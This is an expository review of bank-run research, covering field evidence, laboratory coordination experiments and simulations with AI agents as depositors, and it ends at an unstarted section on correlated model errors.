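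Depositors who had been with the bank for a long time, or who had borrowed from it, were less likely to run. Social networks also influenced who ran, although Iyer and Puri report in an earlier version of their paper that this influence was weaker for depositors with a long or close relationship with the bank. A depositor who follows her acquaintances may think they have learned something about the bank's loans, or she may just fear withdrawing too late. It is hard to distinguish these motives from withdrawal records alone. The depositors who ran did not return, even though the bank was solvent.

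*A Tale of Two Runs* (Iyer, Puri and Ryan, 2016) compares two runs on the same bank, one when its risk of insolvency was low and one when it was high. Staff and depositors with loans from the bank were less likely than others to run in the first case and more likely in the second. The bank went into receivership after the second shock, according to an early draft of the study.

The change suggests that people close to the bank could tell roughly how much danger it was in. Other traits that affected withdrawals had little to do with the bank's condition. In both runs, people with older accounts were less likely to withdraw, and people who had made frequent transactions were more likely to. The same bad news could therefore cause a larger run at one bank than at another simply because their depositors differed.

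## Laboratory experiments with human depositors

Economists can rarely tell from withdrawal records whether depositors doubted a bank's loans or feared what other depositors would do. In the laboratory, they can rule out doubts about the loans by telling participants exactly what the bank's investment pays.

In *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011) use a simplified version of Diamond and Dybvig's bank. Ten students sit at separate computers and may not talk. Each starts a round with one experimental dollar in the bank and decides whether to withdraw it. Nobody needs the money early. If everyone leaves the money in, each dollar becomes two. The bank pays each person who withdraws a fixed amount above one dollar. If it cannot pay them all in full, they share what it has and those who stayed get nothing. The table shows a participant's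 choice when the fixed amount is 1.54.

| Others who withdraw | If she withdraws | If she stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0 |

The tipping point here is 30%, so 70% of the group must stay for those who stay to earn as much as those who leave. A higher payment for early withdrawal raises the share who must stay.

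### How many must stay

Arifovic and colleagues ran the game with eight groups, four in Canada and four in Beijing. Each group played ten rounds at each of seven levels of the early payment. Half the groups started with the lowest payment and half with the highest.

| Early payment | Share who must stay | What the eight groups did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1.18 | 10% to 30% | All stayed, almost from the first round |
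| 1.33 | 50% | All settled on staying |
| 1.54 | 70% | Six ran, one settled on staying, and one kept between six and eight people in the bank |
| 1.67 and 1.82 | 80% and 90% | All ran |

"All run" was an equilibrium at all of these payments, but no group ended there when half or fewer had to stay, so the possibility of a run is not enough to make people run. The economist Temzelides predicted in 1997 that groups would avoid runs only if less than half had to stay, so these students were somewhat more willing to stay than his theory implied. But when 80% had to stay, every group ended in a run that cost its members half what they could have earned.

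Diamond's numerical example falls between these cases. About 44 of its 75 patient depositors, or 58%, must stay for waiting to earn more than withdrawing. The journal version, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013), tested more values of this required share and found that outcomes varied when it was 60% or 70%. A group's history also mattered in that range. In the 2011 draft, groups that had just played easier rounds tended to begin the 70% rounds with more people staying.

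Some participants tried to rescue the group. By the draft's estimates, someone who knew that the group had fallen one person short of the number needed in the last round had about a 56% chance of keeping their money in during the next round, even though withdrawing had just paid better. If the group had been five people short, the chance was about 14%.

### Forced withdrawals and better information

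Real depositors sometimes have to withdraw, whatever they think of the bank. *Bank runs as coordination failures* (Garratt and Keister, 2009) found that runs were rare when participants knew how many people would be forced to withdraw, but frequent when the number was random. An earlier version, Garratt's *Bank Runs*, reports frequent runs even when the forced withdrawals were unlikely to make the bank fail. A likely reason is that participants could not tell whether someone had withdrawn out of need or fear.

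The bank in *Born to Run* (Belotti, Campioni and colleagues, 2021) was also hard to bring down. It had five depositors, and withdrawing was the best choice only if at least four people did so. Random need therefore caused runs even though the bank needed few people to leave their money in.

Garratt and Keister also varied how many chances participants had to withdraw. Going through a run made people much more likely to withdraw later if they had several chances in each game than if they had only one.

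More chances to withdraw can also calm depositors if they expect to learn something in the meantime. In Schotter and Yorulmazer (2009), *On the dynamics and severity of bank runs*, participants were more willing to wait if they expected to learn more as the crisis developed. Runs were also less severe when some participants were insiders who knew the bank's quality, and even limited deposit insurance helped. Because the bank's quality mattered, the experiment involves uncertainty about the bank as well as beliefs about what other depositors will do.

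The result for insiders fits the Indian records, in which staff and borrowers were less likely to run when the bank's risk of insolvency was low. In *Depositors' Behaviour in Times of Mass Deposit Withdrawals*, a review of field and laboratory evidence, Kiss similarly concludes that depositors who are likely to collect information about their bank, such as educated or well-connected ones, make a run less likely if the bank has no underlying problem.

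### A forecast with no information in it

Sunspots, the irrelevant public events that could in theory set off a run, are almost impossible to identify in banking records, but experimenters can create them in a laboratory. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) showed each group of ten participants a forecast of either many or few withdrawals before every round. They told participants that a computer generated the forecasts at random and that the experimenter knew no better than the participants what would happen. Each forecast had an 80% chance of being the same as the one before.

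Eighteen groups each played 50 paid rounds, with six groups at each of three levels of early payment. In theory, a group could follow the forecasts at any level.

| Share who must stay | Groups | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All six | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 70% | The four that followed throughout | 0.4 to 2.1 | 7.8 to 8.5 |
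| 90% | All six | 8.1 | 8.8 |

Participants ignored the forecasts when 20% or 90% had to stay, leaving their money in at 20% and withdrawing it at 90%. At 70%, four of the six groups switched between leaving their money in and withdrawing it as the forecasts changed, for all 50 rounds. Their banks never ran out of money after a forecast of few withdrawals, but ran out in 71% to 86% of the rounds with a forecast of many.

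The other two groups followed the forecasts for about the first 20 or 25 rounds. Twice in that time, too many people withdrew despite a forecast of few withdrawals. Both groups then stopped following the forecasts and ran in nearly every round. People seem to follow a meaningless signal only while they see others following it.

The design gave participants reason to follow the forecasts. In six practice rounds, Arifovic and Jiang fixed the number of withdrawals so that each forecast came true. Participants could therefore learn to follow the forecasts before any money was at stake, but people outside the laboratory get no such practice with a random event. The experiment shows that a public signal with no information about the bank can cause runs on a sound bank, but it does not measure how often this would happen.

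Arifovic and Jiang conclude that officials should choose their words with particular care in a crisis. They mention a public letter from June 2008 in which Senator Charles Schumer questioned whether the bank IndyMac could survive. People blamed the letter for a panic among the bank's depositors. The letter was about IndyMac's actual condition, so it may have informed depositors as well as coordinating them.

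Public information about fundamentals may be less disruptive than theory allows. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu describe a 2004 experiment by Heinemann and colleagues on a related coordination game. Some participants saw the fundamentals exactly, while others each saw a private estimate that contained some error. Theory predicts several possible outcomes only for the first group, but people in both groups followed the same kind of rule, acting when the fundamentals passed a threshold, although the thresholds could differ.

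### Ten depositors or eighty

A real bank has far more than ten depositors. In most of the theory, the number of depositors should not matter, because the tipping point is a share of them. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020) tested this by linking laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. It compared groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90, with 1,246 participants in total, using the same game, random forecasts and 50 paid rounds.

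| Early payment | Forecasts | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | Usually the same as the last one | 6 stayed | 4 stayed |
| 1.54 | Usually the same as the last one | 4 stayed, 2 ran | 4 ran |
| 1.54 | Equally likely to be either | 1 stayed, 3 ran, 2 followed the forecasts | 4 ran |

When half of the depositors had to stay, group size made no difference. When 70% had to stay, all eight large groups ended in a run, but only five of the twelve small ones did.

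Large and small groups began with similar levels of withdrawals. In the next round, 18% of the people in large groups switched from staying to withdrawing, compared with 10% in small groups. One possible reason is that a person in a group of ten can change the total by 10% and may hope that staying will lead others to stay, while a person in a group of 80 has little effect on the total. People may also find it harder to guess what a large group will do.

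The second row of the table weakens the earlier result on forecasts. The groups in it had the same payoffs, size and type of forecast as those in the 2014 experiment, but none of the six followed the forecasts to the end, compared with four of six in 2014. In total, four of twelve such groups followed a meaningless signal for the whole game, so the effect is real but does not occur reliably.

No large group was still following the forecasts at the end, but the forecasts may have influenced how the game began. In the first paid round at the 1.54 payment, 64% of people in large groups withdrew when the forecast was for many withdrawals, compared with 31% when it was for few. A bank that fails in its first run does not get another round, so this early difference may matter more for real banks than the outcome after 50 rounds.

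*Born to Run* studied 198 students in smaller banks of 5, 7 or 10 depositors. Leaving normally paid 122 points. Staying paid 150 if everyone stayed, but in the bank of five it paid only 117 if two others left and 7 if all four did. At every bank size, about 65% of depositors had to stay for staying to pay more than leaving. Participants played 20 or 25 rounds, in a newly mixed group each time.

About 40% of depositors withdrew in the first round, and nearly all did by the end. Even among people with the same expectations about others, those in banks of ten were 5 or 6 percentage points more likely to withdraw than those in banks of five. The results for five depositors contrast with those of Garratt and Keister, who saw few runs when they did not add a random need to withdraw. In *Born to Run*, withdrawing was already the best choice if two others withdrew, so small size alone does not make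 a bank safe. Constantly changing partners may also have made runs more likely, since no group had time to build trust.

### Seeing other people withdraw

In the experiments with forecasts, participants chose at the same time. Letting them choose in turn and see earlier choices should make a run easier to avoid, because each person who stays gives the next one a reason to stay. But in *Panic bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García (2018) found that people who saw others withdraw did the same, even when in theory they should have stayed. They overestimated the chance that a run had begun, and people who particularly disliked losses were more prone to this.

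These participants don't fit the claim that each depositor in a run chooses sensibly. Withdrawing may have made sense given what they believed, but the belief was mistaken. Real runs may include both mistaken depositors and depositors who respond correctly to danger, and the mistaken ones could create that danger.

In another experiment, reported in *Ki rohan a bankba?* ("Who rushes to the bank?", 2018), participants could make a costly effort to arrive early. They tried equally hard whether or not others would see their choices. Some hurried because they did not realise that visible choices could prevent a run. Others apparently hurried so that people behind them would see them leave their money in the bank.

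A change in the rules can reduce these mistaken withdrawals. Kiss (2022) let depositors move their money to a priority account, a mechanism economists had designed to remove the run equilibrium. This option reduced both ordinary coordination failures and the panics that began when people saw others withdraw.

Withdrawals can also spread from one bank to another. In *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion*, Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu found that withdrawals at one bank made depositors at a second bank expect withdrawals there too, which led them to take out their own money. This happened only when the first bank's troubles were evidence about the second bank's condition. Other experimenters have seen runs spread between banks with independent finances, so contagion may not always depend on such evidence.

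### Students and small stakes

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and had little to lose. In *Ten Isn't Large!*, someone who stayed while everyone else ran gave up 25 euro cents, and participants earned an average of 22 euros for a two-hour session. A treasurer with $10 million in one bank might be much less willing to stay in the hope that others will follow. She might also study the bank more carefully and telephone other depositors, which most participants could not do.

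These differences make the exact thresholds unreliable, so a real bank is not necessarily safe when only half of its depositors have to stay. The comparisons are more dependable, because similar students faced similar stakes and only the rules changed. The best-supported finding is that runs depend on how many people must stay, which held in Canada, China and Europe. The finding that empty signals matter most when neither choice is obviously safer rests on fewer groups. It suggests that capital or deposit insurance that reduces the number of depositors who must stay should also make a bank less vulnerable to rumours.

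## Experiments with AI agents placed in a run

Researchers have begun replacing the students in such experiments with language models, AI systems that read and produce text. Some use a model as a cheap substitute for a human depositor. Others study what the model itself would do if it managed somebody's money.

An AI agent used as a stand-in for people has to copy their mistakes, such as joining a run because others have withdrawn when it would pay to stay. An agent that manages deposits should avoid those mistakes, whether or not its choices look human, so the same result can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

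### Models that stand in for people

In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, Kazinnik (2024) had a language model answer survey questions in the roles of many depositors with different backgrounds. *Online Appendix for "Bank Run, Interrupted"* describes the scenario in a later version. The respondent has some uninsured deposits and hears about a run on another bank in her state. She then sees a post from a popular user telling everyone to get their money out.

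She then sees, at random, an email or text message from her bank, a friend who has already withdrawn money, or a headline in which the president or the head of the central bank vouches for the banks. Other respondents see an article about the Great Depression, a weather report or nothing more. In March 2025, 1,200 Americans took the same survey, so Kazinnik could compare their answers with those of the model, Gemma.

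The journal version of *Bank Run, Interrupted* reports that direct, personal messages from the bank made the AI agents substantially less inclined to withdraw if the messages were strongly reassuring and explicitly addressed the bank's survival. Kazinnik then used the agents' answers in a simulation of 600 connected depositors, who become more worried as their neighbours withdraw. She chose how strong that influence was, so the simulation can compare messages but can't show how fast a real run would spread.

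The human benchmark also has few respondents from some groups. A quarter of Gemma's respondents had not finished high school, compared with only 1% of the human respondents, about 12 people. Both Gemma's answers and the human answers were hypothetical, with no money at stake.

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) let AI agents playing depositors react to each other. They simulated three banks with 50 depositors each: Silicon Valley Bank; First Republic, which failed in May 2023; and a safer regional bank. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini received figures on the bank's condition, the previous round's withdrawal rate, and posts from a depositor's online contacts, then decided whether that depositor would withdraw.

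Rajan and Ruaño first compared the model's choices with those of people in a laboratory experiment who had chosen between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return. Like the people, the model moved towards the safer bank as the fragile one became more vulnerable. It withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was high. Its choices varied less than people's, which is a drawback when using it to stand in for human depositors, because a few nervous ones can start a run.

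In the main simulation, Silicon Valley Bank lost 30% of its deposits and First Republic lost 40%, and both failed. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. This matches the order of events in 2023, but Rajan and Ruaño had scripted part of the decline of both failed banks and had set the simulation to close Silicon Valley Bank once it lost a quarter of its deposits.

The reported withdrawal rate was 81.3% for uninsured depositors and 34.5% for insured ones. A higher rate for uninsured depositors is plausible, but 81.3% can't be the share of uninsured money that left. Even if every withdrawal had come from an uninsured depositor, that share would have been at most about 59% at any of the three banks. The figure may count attempts to withdraw, some of which could have gone unpaid because each bank could pay out only 10% of its deposits per round.

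The instructions also explain part of the gap. In the published single-bank version, they warn the depositor that she is uninsured and will probably lose most or all of her money if the bank fails. They also list worried neighbours and recent withdrawals as reasons to withdraw her money. A model that follows these instructions will produce social contagion whether or not real depositors behave that way.

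Rajan and Ruaño define the spillover rate as how strongly bad news about Silicon Valley Bank raises the perceived risk at First Republic. In the study's best-known result, they place a tipping point near 0.10, above which First Republic fails in most simulations. The table shows how often it failed in 20 simulations of each kind.

| Links between the two banks | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
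| Spillover of 0.30 only | 5% |
| Online network only | 5% |
| Shared depositors only | 20% |
| Shared depositors and online network | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Links that did little harm alone were dangerous together, because a depositor with accounts at both banks brings the panic across and the network then spreads it. But these figures do not support an exact tipping point at a spillover of 0.10. With both shared depositors and the network, First Republic failed in 65% of simulations with no spillover, but in a reported 35% to 55% at a spillover of 0.15. The failure rate rises most clearly between 0.15 and 0.30.

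Simple rule-based depositors with no language model gave much the same results. Rajan and Ruaño conclude that the contagion comes from the structure of the simulation, not from peculiarities of the language model. Their study is therefore better evidence of how connections between depositors could spread a run than of how AI agents would behave in one.

### Fifteen AI depositors and one bank

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, studied how the models themselves behave. In their test environment, FRAIL, 15 AI agents each keep about one unit of money in the same bank. In each of 12 rounds, an agent can withdraw its deposit at 1.00 per unit, but it cannot return afterward. If it stays to the end and the bank survives, it receives 1.114.

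The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets. Each unit of these assets pays 1.131 at the end but sells for only 0.85 before then. If all the agents stay, the bank ends up with about 18.18 and owes 16.71, so it can pay everyone.

Withdrawals use up this margin. Once the cash is gone, the bank has to sell 1.18 units of assets for each unit it pays out. Those assets would have been worth 1.33 at the end, when the bank would have owed only 1.114, so each withdrawal costs it about 0.22. The bank becomes insolvent when withdrawals pass 8.48 units, which means it can survive eight withdrawals but not nine.

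An agent whose money is still in the bank when the bank fails gets at most about 0.82. If it could decide only once, it should stay when it thinks the bank has at least a 60% chance of surviving. Both "all stay" and "all run" are equilibria, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models in five episodes each, with the same model playing all 15 depositors. In the baseline, the agents could not communicate and saw only the bank's overall position at the end of the previous round. Nobody instructed them to harm the bank. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 episodes, or 77%. It failed in all five episodes with four of the models and survived all five only with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

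Five episodes are too few to rank the models. A model with no survivals in five episodes could still have a true survival rate of up to 43%, and one with five survivals could have a rate as low as 57%. The overall failure rate is better supported because failures occurred with six of the seven models.

Results from two other games help explain the failures. In one, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. The borrower defaulted in 83% of episodes, including all five with DeepSeek. In the other, a project goes ahead if backers pledge at least 14 of a possible 15 units. This requires more agreement than the bank game does, yet the project succeeded in 77% of episodes.

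The agents could therefore coordinate when they stood to lose little if others didn't cooperate. A backer whose project fails gets the pledge back and loses only some interest, whereas a depositor who stays too long loses part of the deposit. Every withdrawal makes that loss more likely.

### How much the rules contributed

Some features of FRAIL make a run more likely. Each agent states a probability of withdrawing rather than choosing whether to withdraw, and the computer draws the outcome. If every agent gives only 7% in every round, an average of 58% will have left after 12 rounds, and the bank will fail about half the time. The agents could not allow for this because nobody told them how many rounds there would be.

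This is only part of the explanation, because the average stated probability in the baseline rose from a modest level towards 53% over the rounds. The agents were responding to the bank's decline, and their responses made it worse.

The instructions may also have encouraged withdrawals. They tell the agent that it is "simulating the behavior of a single depositor" and remind it that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of danger, but they do not tell it to earn as much as possible for an owner. Some agents may therefore have been acting as stand-ins for human depositors, imitating people in a panic.

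Fu and colleagues did not test people, so it is also unclear whether people would have done better. In the experiments by Arifovic and colleagues, all eight groups of ten students settled on staying when the bank needed half of them to stay. FRAIL's bank needs about seven of 15, a slightly smaller share. But the students started each round with a new deposit and could learn from earlier mistakes, while in FRAIL one bad round damages the bank for all later rounds.

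### Promising to stay

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents three ways to promise not to withdraw. The environment enforced these promises, so an agent that had made one couldn't take its money out while the promise lasted.

- **Paid commitments:** The bank offers chosen depositors extra money if they agree to stay for a set time. It pays only if it survives, and a depositor who accepts cannot back out.
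- **Unpaid agreements:** The bank asks depositors to commit for nothing. They can leave after giving one round's notice. Those who sign can see how much money the agreement covers, and the bank can show the total to others.
- **Depositor coalitions:** Depositors organise themselves. Members can see each other's balances and can vote to publish the total. Leaving takes three rounds, and a member who leaves can't rejoin.

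The table shows how many of five episodes the bank survived with each model.

| Model | No scheme | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
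| **Bank failures in 35 episodes** | **77%** | **46%** | **29%** | **26%** |

Coalitions reduced the failure rate from 77% to 26%, and all nine remaining failures involved the two GPT models. The results for coalitions and unpaid agreements differed by only one episode. Unpaid agreements worked better than coalitions in the lending game, so the best scheme may depend on the situation.

Episodes with more early commitment succeeded more often. When agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. The second group includes the baseline, where agents could not commit money. Without the baseline, bank survival still rose from 58% in the episodes with the least early commitment to 91% in those with the most.

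Fu and colleagues attribute this to confidence. One uncommitted depositor, played by Claude Sonnet 5, cited the 5.6 units that others had committed and the absence of withdrawals, and estimated its chance of leaving at 5%.

Simple arithmetic may explain as much. The bank fails only if more than 8.48 of the 15 units leave, so it is safe while at least 6.52 units, or 43%, are locked in. Under coalitions, agents locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round, which is almost enough. Depositors outside the coalition still had an average withdrawal probability of around 20% per round. At that rate, more than nine in ten would leave within 12 rounds, but the bank could survive their departure.

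A coalition works much like the suspension of withdrawals in Diamond and Dybvig's model, except that the depositors limit their own withdrawals, so the coalition doesn't depend on the bank closing at the right moment.

Paying depositors to commit was less effective. If everyone stays, the bank has only about 1.47 units to spare, so a bonus of 0.10 for each of 15 depositors would use all of it. Promised bonuses also count as debts and bring the bank closer to insolvency. The bank made few offers, and agents committed an average of 8.9 units, compared with 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 in coalitions.

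Broad early commitment thus mattered more than payment in these games. But the schemes also differed in what the agents could see, and Fu and colleagues did not test payment and information separately. A paid scheme with a public total from the start might have done better.

### Learning by trial and error

Anand and colleagues tested AI investors in a mutual fund model from the theory of global games, where 30 of 50 investors decide whether to redeem their shares. When everyone knows the fundamentals, θ, both "all stay" and "all redeem" are equilibria if θ is between 0.50 and about 0.77.

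Some of their investors were Q-learning programs, which start without knowing the rules and learn by trial and error. Each program keeps estimates of what redeeming and staying pay at each level of θ. After each choice, it moves the estimate for that choice a tenth of the way towards the payoff it just received. It usually makes the choice with the higher estimate but sometimes picks at random, less and less often over 500,000 rounds.

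These programs coordinated well when the fund could not default. They all redeemed when θ was below 0.558 and all stayed when it was higher. At that threshold, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if every other active investor tossed a coin. The programs choose almost at random early in training, which may be why they settle on this threshold.

Anand and colleagues then made default possible. The fund now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, before the cost of redemptions. The average payment was unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages should have behaved as before. But the programs kept redeeming at values of θ up to about 0.85, even though above 0.77 staying pays more on average whatever the others do.

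For example, suppose θ = 0.80 and a program has correctly learned that staying pays an average of 1.60 when everyone stays. Each default lowers its estimate by a tenth, so five in a row take it to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.94, which is below the certain 1.00 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but training is long enough for such streaks to occur.

The program now redeems and receives 1.00 each time. It observes the payoff from staying only when it happens to pick that choice at random, so it rarely corrects the mistake. Researchers call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The program's redemptions also reduce what the others get by staying.

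At θ = 0.80, the programs first learned to stay, then drifted towards redeeming. The drift started later when they gave less weight to each new result. Making defaults less severe, while keeping the average payment the same, also reduced excessive redemptions. So the programs' mistake comes from rare, large losses combined with too little exploration, and an AI system that reasons from a description of the fund would not necessarily make it.

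### Reasoning from the rules

To test such a system, Anand and colleagues gave DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model from 2025, the fund's exact payoff formula and told it to maximise its return. Each of the 30 investors was a separate call to the model and made one decision.

When one choice was clearly better, all 30 investors made it. The possibility of default made almost no difference, because the model worked with averages. Between 0.50 and 0.77, however, some investors redeemed and others stayed, even though they had the same instructions and the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

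The investors split because they expected different things of each other, not because of arithmetic errors. At θ = 0.55, the correct break-even point is 13.3 redemptions by others, and the model's reasoning gave an average of 13.6. Investors who expected the others to choose the outcome best for everyone stayed, while those who expected caution, gave the others even odds of redeeming, or prepared for the worst redeemed. Each of these approaches is reasonable, and nothing in the instructions favoured one over the rest.

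The split disappeared when each investor saw θ only through a private signal. All 30 reasoned that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff, and redemptions changed around the predicted threshold of 0.572. In one round at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals differed. The theory predicts an average of about 22 redemptions at that θ, so the match is close but not exact.

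Private signals made the investors more predictable, but investors who follow the theory can still run on the fund. At a θ of 0.55, which lies in the panic zone, 16 of them left a fund that would have paid them more if everyone had stayed.

The instructions may also have made the theory easy to recognise. They described how the computer drew each signal, and the model mentioned global games by name in some of its reasoning. An agent that reads news and market prices gets no such description. Anand and colleagues expect investors' beliefs to vary more when they know less about each other's signals.

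The wording of the choice also affected the agents' willingness to run. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and shares and described two abstract actions instead, fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback makes models more cautious about money, but they did not test this explanation.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

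Fu and colleagues found that most of their models ran on a viable bank, while Anand and colleagues concluded that reasoning by language models improves stability. Part of the difference is that Anand and colleagues were comparing language models with Q-learning programs, which redeemed even more. Where both outcomes were possible, their language model also produced redemptions that left investors worse off.

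The timing of decisions probably explains much of the rest. Investors in the fund choose only once, so if they split, the split is final. In FRAIL, agents that stay see the withdrawals and can still leave, but agents that leave can't come back, so mistaken withdrawals accumulate.

Fu and colleagues also deliberately chose a bank near the point where failure becomes likely, while Anand and colleagues covered a wide range of fundamentals, including many easy cases. This difference matters less than it might seem. Fu and colleagues gave the bank more cash and better assets in a test with four of the models. By the same calculation as before, it could survive 11 withdrawals, so only four of the 15 agents had to stay, but it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes.

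The models also differed: Anand and colleagues used one from 2025, and Fu and colleagues used seven that were available in September 2026. A later DeepSeek model was the only one that never lost FRAIL's bank, but it lost all five episodes of the lending game in which no commitments were possible, so DeepSeek models are not steady in general. Fu and colleagues had to run it at a low reasoning setting because it often failed to finish its answer at the higher one.

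Finally, one team asked its agents to seek the highest return and gave them a formula, while the other asked the model to simulate a depositor and warned it about heavy withdrawals. Neither team tested its agents with the other's instructions and timing, so the experiments can't show which difference matters most.

### Mixed depositors and real owners

All the agents in a FRAIL episode used the same model, and Anand and colleagues also tested one type of investor at a time. A real bank would have human depositors alongside agents built on different models. Averaging the results for single models isn't enough to predict how such a mixed group would behave.

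FRAIL can pay eight withdrawals, so it would survive if seven of its depositors used a model that always stayed and the other eight used one that always ran. It would fail if nine used the model that ran. But a model that stays among copies of itself might leave when it sees eight others withdraw. DeepSeek's perfect record does not show how it would react to such a run, and Anand and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work.

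None of these agents managed real money for a real owner, whose instructions could make an agent more or less likely to run. In FRAIL, staying earns 11.4%, which justifies considerable risk. The treasurer with $10 million at Silicon Valley Bank had little to gain by staying, so even a 0.5% chance of failure justified moving the money. An agent with her incentives would have a much stronger reason to run than any agent in FRAIL, unless deposit insurance covered the money or the owner had told it to wait for approval.

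## Experiments on whether AI agents act alike

Danielsson and Uthemann's warning about a "risk monoculture" depends on the premise that agents built on the same or similar models will read a signal the same way and act together. Experiments can test this premise. Fu and colleagues gave all 15 depositors in each episode the same model, so their results do not show how much sharing a model contributed to the runs.

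Agents could act alike for several reasons. They may receive the same input, such as one vendor's figures or one alarming news story. They may run on the same model or on similarly trained models. Or each may deliberately match what it predicts the others will do, as depositors do in a panic run. Prevention depends on the reason. For example, using several models would not help much if they all relied on the same false report.

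### How much likeness a run needs

Suppose AI agents manage all 100 deposits in Diamond's bank, where the tipping point is 56%, and each agent has a 30% chance of withdrawing on a given day. If they decide independently, about 30 withdraw, and the chance that 57 or more do is about 1 in 50 million. If they all copy a single decision, all 100 withdraw on 30% of days, though the average is still 30 withdrawals a day.

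Agents may also copy each other only partly. In the table, each agent follows a shared decision some of the time and otherwise makes its own. Correlation is 0 for unrelated choices and 1 for identical ones.

| How often each agent follows the shared decision | Correlation between two agents | Chance that 57 or more withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | about 1 in 50 million |
| 20% of the time | 0.04 | 0.2% |
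| 40% of the time | 0.16 | 19% |
| 50% of the time | 0.25 | 29% |
| Always | 1 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.25, two agents still make different choices 32% of the time, compared with 42% if they were independent. Someone comparing a few agents might hardly notice that they act alike, but the bank is almost as likely to fail as if the agents were identical. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, in which n agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents, or about four here.

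The calculation leaves out any reaction to other people's withdrawals. If agents became more likely to leave after seeing 30 others go, even less correlation could be enough.

### Matching without communicating

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for matching an unknown partner's answer, and the rest for giving a different one. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each rule, with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows how often two answers matched.

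| Rule | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Models gave similar answers even when they had no reason to, and answers from different models were still more alike than answers from different people. Models also matched deliberately, choosing the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when any positive number would do and in 78.8% when matching brought a reward.

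Models had more trouble giving different answers, partly because they are poor at choosing at random. They did better when told to list many answers and then pick one randomly. Some models adapted far more than others. When the rules rewarded different answers, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11% of the time, but two copies of Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time, about as often as under the other rules.

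Rewarding models for matching is the closer comparison to a bank run. The experiment shows that models can coordinate without communicating, but not whether they would settle on staying or running. Staying pays everyone more if everyone does it, which might help models choose it, whereas in the experiment no city was a better answer than another.

### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

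Accuracy affected agreement between models more than having the same developer did. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement between two models. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 or 14 points more often than two average models.

Some of this agreement has causes other than similarity between the models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so measuring agreement against random choice exaggerates how alike the models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is. Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share mistakes.

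Later studies mostly find substantial likeness too, though its size varies with the task:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. On one set of questions, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, while those of a leading and an openly available model had a correlation of only 0.07. On a second set, the difference between leading and open models was smaller.
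- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some of this may be unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 30% chance are both far off if it happens.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) points the other way. Across 62 tasks, the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had almost unrelated patterns of error, with a correlation of 0.12. The weaker models averaged 0.90 with each other.

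Models can also all fail together more often than their average correlation suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on a mixed set of 480 questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of the questions, or 3.3%, while a standard calculation from their average correlation predicted 0.11%. Sixteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is relevant to bank runs because the rare day when nearly everyone makes the same choice matters most to a bank.

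### Better traders with a common weakness

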